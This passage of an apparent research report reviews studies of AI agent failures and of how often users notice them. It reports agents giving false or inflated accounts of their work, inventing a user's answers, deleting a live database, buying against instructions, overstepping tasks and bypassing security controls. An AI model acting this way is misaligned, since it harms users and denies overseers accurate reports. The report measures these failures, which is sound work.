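One case can show that this happens, but not how often. Most of the details come from Lemkin's own posts, and it is unclear from the reports whether every record was recovered. The agent's statement that it had "panicked" isn't evidence of what caused the deletion, because the same kind of self-report was wrong about the rollback. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, improving rollback and starting work on a planning-only mode for the agent. These changes address the deletion and the recovery but don't make the agent's statements about recovery more accurate.

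### Disputed purchases

When an agent buys the wrong thing, fixing the mistake depends on other companies, and the user may have to prove what the agent was allowed to do. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, imagines a user who asks for a shirt under $30 and adds "do not buy it". The agent orders one anyway. The shop has a record of a valid order from the user's account, the agent's provider has a record of the instruction, and the payment service has a record of the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task.

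Luitel proposes attaching a reference number and a signed statement of the task's limits to each task as it passes through all three companies. The shop would check the limits before taking the money and could refuse an order that exceeds them, which is better than a refund. Google's Agent Payments Protocol already produces records of the limits a user approved, but it doesn't specify who bears the loss.

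The AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, would require some record-keeping. Senator Mark Warner introduced the bill in the US Senate on July 21, 2026, after publishing a draft in June. Its main purpose is to promote competition, and it would make large platforms open their functions to agents that users have authorised, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). A summary of the draft from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) says that an agent with access to a person's email and credit cards must behave in a "fiduciary-like" manner, which roughly means putting that person's interests first.

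According to Luitel, the bill would generally require agents that act for users to record their actions in real time, and would direct the federal standards institute to find or develop ways to verify what a user had authorised. It would not expressly require companies to link their records, so the dispute over the shirt could remain unresolved. The official text, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), is the bill as introduced, so its requirements are only proposals.

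## Logs of agents in everyday use

Logs of everyday use show what people do on their own projects, whereas people in an experiment check an agent's work because a researcher has asked them to. Most published logs come from programmers, and they contain only what the user typed and what the agent did and wrote.

### Finding errors through objections

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions with coding agents from 1,639 repositories, which store a project's files and their history. Developers had published 14,789 of the sessions with SpecStory, a tool that saves chats as files. The other 5,785 came from SWE-chat, the collection Yang and colleagues used to audit 435 work reports.

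The researchers looked for "misalignment", which they defined as cases where the agent did not do what the developer asked or intended and the developer then objected in the conversation. They had GPT-5.4 analyze each session as a whole, because an objection in the eighth message may make sense only in light of an instruction in the third, and describe each episode with supporting quotations.

This produced 29,896 candidates, many of them wrong. In some, GPT-5.4 had flagged something the developer didn't mind. In others, it had flagged a step as skipped when the step may have taken place outside the saved chat. A second pass removed such cases and left 16,118 episodes. Two experts read 200 of these and judged 93 per cent to be genuine. They also rated how completely the method had covered 30 sessions, with an average score of 1.77 out of 2.

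In one episode, a developer asked an agent to check, item by item, that a task was finished and working. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place. The developer tried the feature and got an error because the database lacked a column the feature needed.

The table shows the percentage of episodes with each kind of problem, and an episode can have more than one kind. Some developers used the agent inside a code editor and others from a command line.

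| Problem | All | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.33 | 32.26 | 49.49 |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95 | 28.39 | 24.31 |
| Reported its own work inaccurately | 22.58 | 20.36 | 26.66 |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82 | 22.89 | 8.49 |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.56 | 12.78 | 9.30 |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.20 | 11.50 | 7.80 |
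| Ran a command wrongly | 2.87 | 2.09 | 4.32 |

Inaccurate self-reporting therefore appeared in about 3,640 episodes. The 22.58 per cent is a share of objections, so it is not a value for r, the share of failures that an agent reports as successes. The data exclude failures that the agent reported as successes and the developer never questioned.

### Cost and repair

In 90.50 per cent of episodes, the developer lost only effort and trust. Another 8.44 per cent involved damage that was easy to reverse, such as a program that no longer ran. Only 11 episodes (0.07 per cent) involved damage that was hard to reverse. In one, an agent destroyed existing users' data by changing a login system's settings.

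The exact split is uncertain, because GPT-5.4's severity ratings matched the experts' in only 64 of 100 cases. When the researchers repeated the analysis on 500 sessions with another model, the two models' ratings differed mainly on whether an episode had caused reversible damage or none. Damage that was hard to reverse stayed below 2 per cent with both models.

In 9.33 per cent of episodes, the problem was visibly resolved within the conversation. Other problems may have been resolved without comment, since people are more likely to report a failure than to confirm that something now works. Of the 1,504 visibly resolved episodes, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected in 91.49 per cent, the developer took over in 5.52 per cent, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99 per cent.

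We can learn little from these last figures about how often agents correct themselves, because the researchers counted an episode only if the developer objected. They would not have counted a mistake that the agent noticed and repaired before the developer said anything.

### Fewer objections over time

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of objections per developer message fell, while the share that involved inaccurate self-reporting grew. That share can grow even as false reports become less common. For example, if objections fell from 20 to 10 per 100 messages and objections to false reports fell from 4 to 3, the share would rise from 20 to 30 per cent.

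The growth in false reports' share of objections is also less certain than the headline result suggests. When Tang and colleagues analysed editor and command-line sessions separately, the share rose in both, but neither rise was statistically significant. Command-line sessions became more common during the period, and false reports make up a larger share of objections in them than in editor sessions, so some of the overall growth probably comes from the change in tools. The share of objections about broken instructions rose significantly in both types of session.

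The change in tools may also explain part of the fall in objections. Developers objected about 13 times per 100 messages in an editor and about 5 times on the command line. Command-line agents may have made fewer mistakes per message, or developers may have been able to see more of the mistakes in an editor. The two groups also used different agents for different tasks, so the logs are not enough to determine why the rates differ.

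### What a quiet log can mean

The person who asked an agent to move a meeting and read "Done" would leave a log with one request, one answer and no objection. On Thursday they might apologise to their two colleagues but never mention the mistake to the agent, so the log would look the same as if everyone had received a notice.

An invented example shows why this makes trends hard to interpret. In each row, users voice 80 per cent of the objections they could make.

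| Situation | Errors | Noticed | Objections in the log | Unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 100 | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| Later, if the agent has improved | 50 | 25 | 20 | 25 |
| Later, if users pay less attention | 100 | 25 | 20 | 75 |

Objections fall by half in both later cases, but unnoticed errors fall by half in one and rise by half in the other. Extracting objections more accurately would not distinguish these cases, because the conversation does not show how many errors went unnoticed.

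In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) tried to count failures whether or not the user complained. Claude Opus 4.6 assessed 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, using lists of warning signs that several models had found in them. It classified 62,557 as failures. The user gave no overt sign of a problem in 79 per cent of these, and the failure was plainly visible in only 12 per cent.

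The 79 per cent overstates how often people stay silent when they could complain. In 63 per cent of conversations, the user wrote only one message and so never responded to an answer. In longer conversations, users gave no overt sign of a problem in half of the failures. Some of the silent users may also have noticed the problem and left. When Potts and Sudhof had newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message requests, failures were much rarer. Most still counted as invisible, but that was almost inevitable because the original users never saw the new answers. The study also looked at chats rather than delegated tasks, so it supports the general point about silence better than any particular rate for agents.

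Later data from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) show that errors can remain even when users object often. The study analysed almost 18,000 sessions recorded up to September 2026. Users of Claude Code pushed back after roughly 46 per cent of prompts, whether the agent wrote nearly all of the code or very little. This is far more often than in the study by Tang and colleagues, partly because *SWE-chat* also counted messages that supplied missing information or redirected the work.

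An automatic security scanner could detect flaws that users had not objected to. It found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines when the agent had written more than 99 per cent of the saved code, compared with 0.12 when people had written all of it. Users had pushed back about as often in both cases. Scanners raise false alarms, and a developer may knowingly accept a weakness, but some of these flaws probably went unnoticed. Users also kept a larger share of the agent's code when it wrote nearly everything. Baumann and colleagues could not tell whether this was because the code suited the task better or because users checked it less closely.

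Some failures that users did notice are missing too. SWE-chat contains only sessions that developers saved with their code, so it omits those in which they abandoned the work. *AgentLogs* (2026), a paper on another collection, describes this as a bias toward successful outcomes. Baumann and colleagues calculated that if 20 per cent of all sessions had been abandoned and deserved a score of zero, the average success rating would fall from 73.2 to 58.6 out of 100.

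### Checking claims in the logs

Researchers can find some unnoticed errors by comparing an agent's claims with its trace. In Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a language model did this for 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and Transluce's own work, and a second model challenged the most serious verdicts. The study found severe "overselling", meaning misleading claims that were flagrant or had serious consequences, in 1.8 per cent of the SWE-chat sessions.

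In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview the user about a plan, but its tool for asking questions was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent invented the user's choices, saved them as decisions and presented a summary. The user objected, asking where the answers had come from, but a comparison with the trace would have exposed the invention even without the objection.

The measured rate depends heavily on the threshold for counting a report as unfaithful. Yang and colleagues counted any unfaithful claim and found at least one in 37 per cent of the reports they sampled from the same collection. Transluce's researchers also found omissions hard to detect, because the judge had to search the entire session for something that never happened. An agent that fails to notify the guests makes an error of omission.

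### Whether experienced users oversee more selectively

Logs can also record how people supervise an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among those who had reached 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between a user's message and the point where it stops.

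Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop approving every action and instead watch for moments when they need to step in. This would explain why both figures rise. But users who have turned off approval prompts can no longer stop a bad action by refusing it, so they have to interrupt. The additional interruptions may therefore replace refusals without adding oversight.

Harder tasks could also produce more interruptions. Anthropic acknowledges this and found that people interrupt more often as tasks become more complex. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later analysis of about 400,000 sessions, found that the estimated value of an average session rose by 27 per cent between October 2025 and April 2026. It did not test whether this increase accounts for the difference between new and experienced users.

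The experienced users may also have been different from the start. The February study covered people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by its publication had averaged about five a day. The newer group includes people who tried the tool and stopped using it. Following the same people from their first session would show whether they changed. The default setting also contributes to the difference between the groups, because Claude Code at the time asked for approval until the user turned this off, and new users may not have known how.

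It is harder to rule out that experienced users pay less attention. Users supplied missing technical context or a correction in only 32 per cent of interruptions, while 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they supply context or a correction in about 3 per cent of turns. That would be close attention if 4 per cent of turns needed it, but poor attention if 20 per cent did. Anthropic has no independent count of errors, so it can't tell which is nearer the truth.

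Some evidence suggests that people choose when to interrupt. In SWE-chat, the agent had just finished a plan in 14.7 per cent of interrupted turns, although finishing a plan accounts for only 0.1 per cent of its recorded actions. Stopping the agent then prevents unwanted changes. The software may encourage these interruptions by presenting the plan for review. Over eight months, however, the overall interruption rate in SWE-chat stayed about the same, even though the share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code rose from under 20 to over 50 per cent.

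Anthropic's employees intervened 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But Claude judged whether those tasks had succeeded, and it could have counted a task with an unnoticed error as a success.

It is plausible that experienced users oversee agents more selectively, but these logs do not establish it. Researchers would need an independent record of errors to check whether these users interrupt more often when something is wrong and less often when nothing is. The 97 per cent approval rate for Claude Code's prompts is no substitute for that record. The comparison has also become harder to repeat. Anthropic has made automatic review the default for many customers, so letting the agent run without manual approval no longer shows that a user chose to trust it.

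### Outside coding

Programmers are unusually well placed to catch an agent's errors because they can run tests, compare two versions of a file and try the program before anyone else uses it. Anthropic warns that in fields where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it, people may be slower to move away from approving each action, or may do so in a different way.

People are increasingly using agents for work other than software engineering. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's February sample from businesses and developers who build on its models, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. By April, writing and data analysis made up about 20 per cent of Claude Code sessions, twice their share in October. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that use of Codex, OpenAI's agent, was growing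 faster among non-developers than among developers. More than 10 per cent of all Codex users ran at least three agents at once at some point each week, which leaves less time to watch any one of them. The paper also describes earlier research on a browser agent from Perplexity, which people used for shopping, travel and learning.

These studies measure what people delegate and how much, but not how often they catch a mistake. *PersonaForge* (2026) comes somewhat closer, reporting a user correction rate of 38.7 per cent across 16,000 sessions, half of them from an assistant that a company's users had for a wider range of professional work. But that figure combines all the sessions, and users can correct only the mistakes they notice. A person who books a flight or moves a meeting through an agent has no test suite to run, and may discover an error only at the airport or in an empty meeting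 room, where no log records it.

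## What users notice, remember and report

Users can describe failures that don't appear in any log, such as two colleagues turning up for a meeting on the wrong day. But they can describe only what they noticed and still remember, and they decide which experiences are worth mentioning.

### Newcomers with two commercial agents

Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people try OpenAI's Operator and a similar agent called Manus. Most of them used chatbots often, but none had used an agent. Each person did two of three tasks, thinking aloud and spending up to 20 minutes on each. The tasks were planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development.

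Most people completed the tasks reasonably well, although the researchers had deliberately chosen tasks that the agents could do. People had trouble knowing what the agent could do and what it needed from them. Some typed only the first step, planning to continue from there, and the agent treated that step as the whole task. Operator had no slide program of its own, so it asked people to press "Take Over", sign in to Google Slides and hand back control. One person thought it was asking them to make the slides themselves, and compared this to giving someone a job and having it thrown back.

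Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a suspected bot. Operator generally froze and showed no error message. A frozen screen could also mean that everything was fine, like the bare prompt that misled Don. Many people did not realise anything had gone wrong, and others blamed the website, their computer's security settings or themselves.

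More information did not always help. The agents' logs were dense and every entry looked the same, so people had trouble finding the important steps. Manus built one person's slides in HTML, the code behind web pages, which that person had not expected and might not have known how to check. Another person noticed that Manus had recommended courses that did not exist.

The researchers were looking for usability problems and did not measure a detection rate. When an agent stalled, the interviewer asked people what they thought was happening, which may have made them more alert than they would have been at home.

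People liked the agents anyway. Average scores on the System Usability Scale, a questionnaire scored out of 100, ranged from 70 to 91 across the combinations of agent and task. Some people praised an agent even when it had failed the task.

The products have changed since these sessions. OpenAI has made Operator part of ChatGPT Agent, and the freezing may be gone. Confusion about who is supposed to do what may last longer, because it depends on people's expectations as well as the software.

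### Complaints on Reddit

People who have used agents for longer often describe their problems online. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities. They looked for "delegation failures", in which an agent carried out a task in a way the user did not expect. They left out general complaints, service outages and problems that were too hard for the agent.

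The researchers developed 23 categories of failure by reading posts, and used a language model to suggest categories they had missed. They then had GPT-5.1 classify the whole collection, which yielded 6,623 instances of failure in 4,367 posts. The table shows the six most common categories.

| What the agent did | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|
| Kept running without making progress | 15.4% |
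| Broke an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departed from the expected course, such as an agreed plan | 11.5% |
| Described its own actions inaccurately | 10.3% |
| Used far more time or money than the task needed | 9.1% |
| Did work outside the task | 7.5% |

The 10.3 per cent represents 679 instances. In one, an agent reported updating 15 files, and the user later discovered that it had missed one. Agents also misdescribed the files and software they were working with (3.2 per cent) and their own tools (3.1 per cent). One agent told its user that it could not send email, although it had access to Gmail. Like the Replit agent's false statement about the rollback, such an error can make a user give up on something that would have worked.

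These figures are shares of the failures people reported, not of the tasks they delegated. About one in ten reported failures (10.3 per cent) was a false account of the agent's actions. Nobody knows how many tasks the writers had delegated, so this figure cannot be used to work out how often agents misdescribe a task, or be compared with the 37 per cent of coding reports in which Yang and colleagues found an unfaithful claim.

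Each failure's share of posts also depends on how often people notice it. Suppose agents get stuck 100 times and misreport their work 100 times, and users notice 90 of the stuck runs but only 20 of the false reports. If one in ten of the failures they notice leads to a Reddit post, Reddit will have nine posts about stuck agents and two about false reports, although the two failures are equally common.

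People are also more likely to post about something unusual or infuriating, and programmers wrote much of this collection. In a check against 95 posts that people had labelled, the classifier was nearly always right when it identified a failure, but it missed about a third of the failures.

### What experienced users remember

Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 people who used agents often. Nearly half worked in software engineering and about a third in research. The researchers first asked each person to describe a time when an agent had failed to meet their expectations. Only 36 described a specific delegation failure, while the others gave less specific answers.

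Each person then read short scenarios illustrating five of the 23 categories and said whether the same kind of thing had happened to them. It had in 187 of the 365 cases. Thirteen of the 16 people who read about an agent giving excessive praise or apologies had experienced this, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. Each of the 23 categories had happened to at least one person, but the unprompted answers covered only 14.

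The researchers ranked the categories by how many people recognised them, then compared this ranking with those from the unprompted answers and the Reddit posts. A rank correlation is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was −0.06 with the unprompted answers and 0.03 with the Reddit posts, so neither showed which failures people had experienced most. The scenarios also have weaknesses, because only 14 to 17 people judged each category and someone who reads a realistic story may wrongly believe they remember a similar event.

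People also rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Across the 23 categories, the correlation between the two ratings was −0.61, so people generally expected the failures they considered more serious to be harder to notice. Failures rated as both serious and hard to notice included bypassing a security control, taking a consequential action without asking, and giving a false account of what the agent had done.

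If these estimates are right, people are most likely to miss the errors that matter most. But the survey did not measure detection. Participants read what the agent had done and then estimated how noticeable it would have been. Measuring detection would have required planting failures in people's work and counting how many they caught. People may not be good at making such estimates. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, most of those who failed to fix a defect were confident in their work. People may also consider a failure more serious because they think they would miss it.

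People who had experienced a failure rated it about half a point easier to notice, on a five-point scale, than people who had not experienced it but found it plausible. This comparison is hard to interpret, because anyone who had the failure without noticing it would have put themselves in the second group. Low figures are similarly ambiguous. Only one person in 14 had known an agent to expose private information, which could mean that it rarely happens or that users rarely find out.

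### How people respond

The survey asked people what they would do about each failure, both immediately and in the longer term. The most common longer-term response was to change the agent's instructions, which made up 36 per cent of the measures proposed by people who had experienced the failure. Other responses depended more on the kind of failure:

- When an agent had exceeded its authority, people tended to restrict its permissions.
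- When an agent had given a false account or had met a target without doing the real work, people tended to check its work by hand.

People who had only imagined a failure were more likely to propose restricting permissions, while those who had experienced one more often changed the instructions or checked the work themselves.

Users can rate a failure as minor even when it causes them a good deal of work. One participant, whose agent had changed more than they asked for, compared the files, discarded all the agent's changes and made the fix themselves. They now review every file comparison instead of "trusting the agent's summary of what it changed". Yet they rated the failure as only slightly serious and said they were somewhat likely to delegate again.

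These responses affect different factors in the earlier formula for unnoticed failures. An instruction such as "always notify the guests" could lower the failure rate, but only if the agent follows it, and agents not following instructions was among the most common complaints on Reddit. Restricting permissions can stop an agent from deleting a calendar, but it can't make the agent send the notices. Checking by hand can catch a missing notice whatever the agent reports, but it takes time on every task. The survey recorded what people said they did or would do, and did not test whether these responses reduced the number of failures they missed.

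### Accounts of using OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes requests through chat apps such as WhatsApp. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 73,093 Reddit posts and comments from late January to late April 2026 by people who had used OpenClaw or tried to. GPT-5 mini labelled each one with what the writer cared about, such as reliability, cost or privacy, and whether they had got it. Where possible, it also recorded a result, such as a finished task or time spent supervising.

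The researchers read 240 excerpts more closely. One theme was that "finishing a run stopped meaning the work was done". Some runs ended before the agent had done anything, and others produced something that looked finished but was not. One user complained that free models would "quietly ship you a stub", a placeholder for unwritten code. Users responded by checking the work themselves. The excerpts show that the problem exists but are too few to show how common it is.

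Costs could be just as hard to see. One user found that OpenClaw had been using a paid model 48 times a day to check whether anything was scheduled, which no one would have known from the finished tasks alone.

Writers were usually satisfied with what the agent had achieved but dissatisfied with having to supervise it. They had got what they cared about in 67.7 per cent of posts about whether a task was done well, but in only 29.4 per cent of posts about supervision. The figure for supervision was below 50 per cent for all six groups of values in the study. Ma and colleagues conclude that the burden of supervision comes from delegation itself, rather than from any particular way of overseeing an agent.

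That conclusion goes further than the posts support. Only 1,914 of the 44,767 posts with a recorded result were about supervision, and people who find supervision easy have little reason to write about it. The study also counted posts, not people, so a few frequent posters could have had a large influence. Users who did not notice a failure might also have written satisfied posts.

The study is more useful on which kinds of oversight annoy people. Users were comfortable with limits they had set in advance and with records they could check when they chose. They objected when the agent interrupted a task to ask about something they had already approved, or when it asked somewhere they could not answer. One person ran OpenClaw on a machine without a screen, so the approval prompts never appeared. In the meeting example, a calendar setting that always notifies guests would work as an advance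 limit and a list of sent notices would work as a record, both without interrupting the user.

Some users gave the agent more access over time. One was arranging a phone number and a debit card for it, which would create more places where something could go wrong unseen.

### Blind and low-vision users

When an agent reports that it has updated a calendar, a sighted user who doubts it can look at the calendar. Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues (2026), in *A11y-CUA Dataset*, point out that agents usually operate a computer as sighted people do, by pointing, clicking and typing, so sighted users can follow along. Blind and low-vision users get little feedback in a form they can use. An agent may let them use a website that was too difficult before, but it may then be their only source of information about what happened there.

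In the *Morae* study (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025), four blind or low-vision people used a browser agent for a week on their own tasks. They made 576 requests that the websites could fulfil, and the researchers checked the results against screenshots and logs.

| Result | Requests |
|---|---|
| Agent reported completion, and the result was correct | 189 |
| Agent reported completion, but had clearly failed | 113 |
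| Agent reported completion, but had settled a choice that the request left open | 182 |
| Agent did not report completion | 92 |

These figures give r, the share of failures that the agent reported as successes. The share was 113 of 205, or 55 per cent, if only the clear failures count, and 295 of 387, or 76 per cent, if the open choices also count as failures. The agent used a model from the GPT-4 generation, so current agents would probably do better.

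One participant asked for the cheapest sparkling water. Several flavours had the same price, and the agent picked one without mentioning the others. According to follow-up interviews, participants did not realise there were other options in 95 per cent of such situations. This figure is rough because the interviews covered only about three such tasks per person. The study also had no sighted participants for comparison, and a sighted person who left the agent to work alone might have missed the other flavours too.

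Checking a result independently can be slow with a screen reader, which speaks the contents of the screen or sends them to a braille display, largely one item at a time. In the follow-up sessions, people completed 25 per cent of tasks with a screen reader alone, taking 217 seconds on average, and 40 per cent with the agent, taking 42 seconds. If checking a result takes nearly as long as producing it by hand, it takes longer than the 2.4 minutes that a check was worth in the earlier illustration. Someone who cannot operate a page without the agent may also be unable to inspect the result there.

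Peng and colleagues then built Morae, an agent that pauses when a choice is unclear and presents the options in a form that a screen reader can use. It also plays sounds as it acts, confirms each completed action, and lets the user ask a second model to check the result. Ten blind or low-vision people compared it with Operator and with the kind of agent used in the field study. They rated their awareness of results at 6.4 out of 7 with Morae, 4.6 with Operator and 2.6 with the older agent. They completed an average of 5.5 tasks with Morae and 3.9 with Operator, but took longer with Morae (129 seconds instead of 87).

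Operator worked in a remote browser and showed it to users as a stream of images, which made the results hard to check with a screen reader. One participant often could not tell whether Operator had made the changes they wanted in Google Calendar. Morae's higher rating shows that people felt better informed, but not that they caught more errors, because a false confirmation could also make someone feel informed. In a separate test, Morae missed about 30 per cent of the points where it should have paused, and about 40 per cent of its pauses were unnecessary or came at the wrong point.

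*Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), a longer study with a newer model, followed eight blind people for three weeks as they gave an agent based on GPT-5 1,258 commands for desktop programs. The agent completed 52.5 per cent of them. When one person asked for custom margins in Microsoft Word, it wrongly reported that there was no such option. In another case, it chose the right format to save a document as a PDF but never pressed the final "Save" button. The researchers judged success from the logs, so the study does not show how many failures the users noticed.

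The success rate covers only tasks that people were willing to delegate. Some users avoided banking, passwords and personal documents, and some stopped trying a type of task after it failed repeatedly. One user wanted the agent to ask "before clicking something important". Several wanted help understanding a screen or getting unstuck, rather than an agent that took over the whole task. This help would leave them in control of the program and better able to judge the result.

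Blind people who check an agent's work often need help from someone or something else. Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Screen Reader Users in the Vibe Coding Era*, studied 16 programmers who used screen readers and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. During a programming task of about an hour, they spent an average of nearly 12 minutes reviewing its output, more than on any other activity. Six of them asked Copilot to help check its own work. One found it hard to review changes that Copilot made directly in files and was "never sure if I've checked everything". Another had Copilot build a visual interface and inspect screenshots of it. He double-checked the code himself, then asked a sighted colleague to look at the interface because he couldn't check its appearance on his own.

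Knowing the subject can also help users notice errors. In interviews for *More Than Just Access* (2026), blind and low-vision people generally could not verify AI descriptions of images and documents on their own, but one caught a wrong measurement because they already knew the subject. The same would apply to an agent's report on its work. A user who knows that a client always acknowledges a new date may become suspicious if the client doesn't reply.

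One possible solution is for agents to work in ways that blind and low-vision users can follow. When Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent completed 78.3 per cent of 60 everyday tasks under normal conditions. It completed 41.7 per cent when it could use only the keyboard, as many screen reader users do, and 28.3 per cent when it was limited to a magnified view. An agent that is easier to follow may therefore make more mistakes, at least for models of that generation.

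Another solution is to require the agent to explain each step. *Navigation Alone Is Not Enough* (Patapati, 2026) describes 225 tasks that test these explanations as well as the result. The agent must not say a change has been made until it is visible in the interface. In 43 tasks, it also has to stop and ask before an important final action, such as a payment. Gemini 3.5 Flash completed 44 per cent of the tasks and got poor scores for its explanations. No blind or low-vision users took part, so the test cannot show whether better explanations would help them catch errors.
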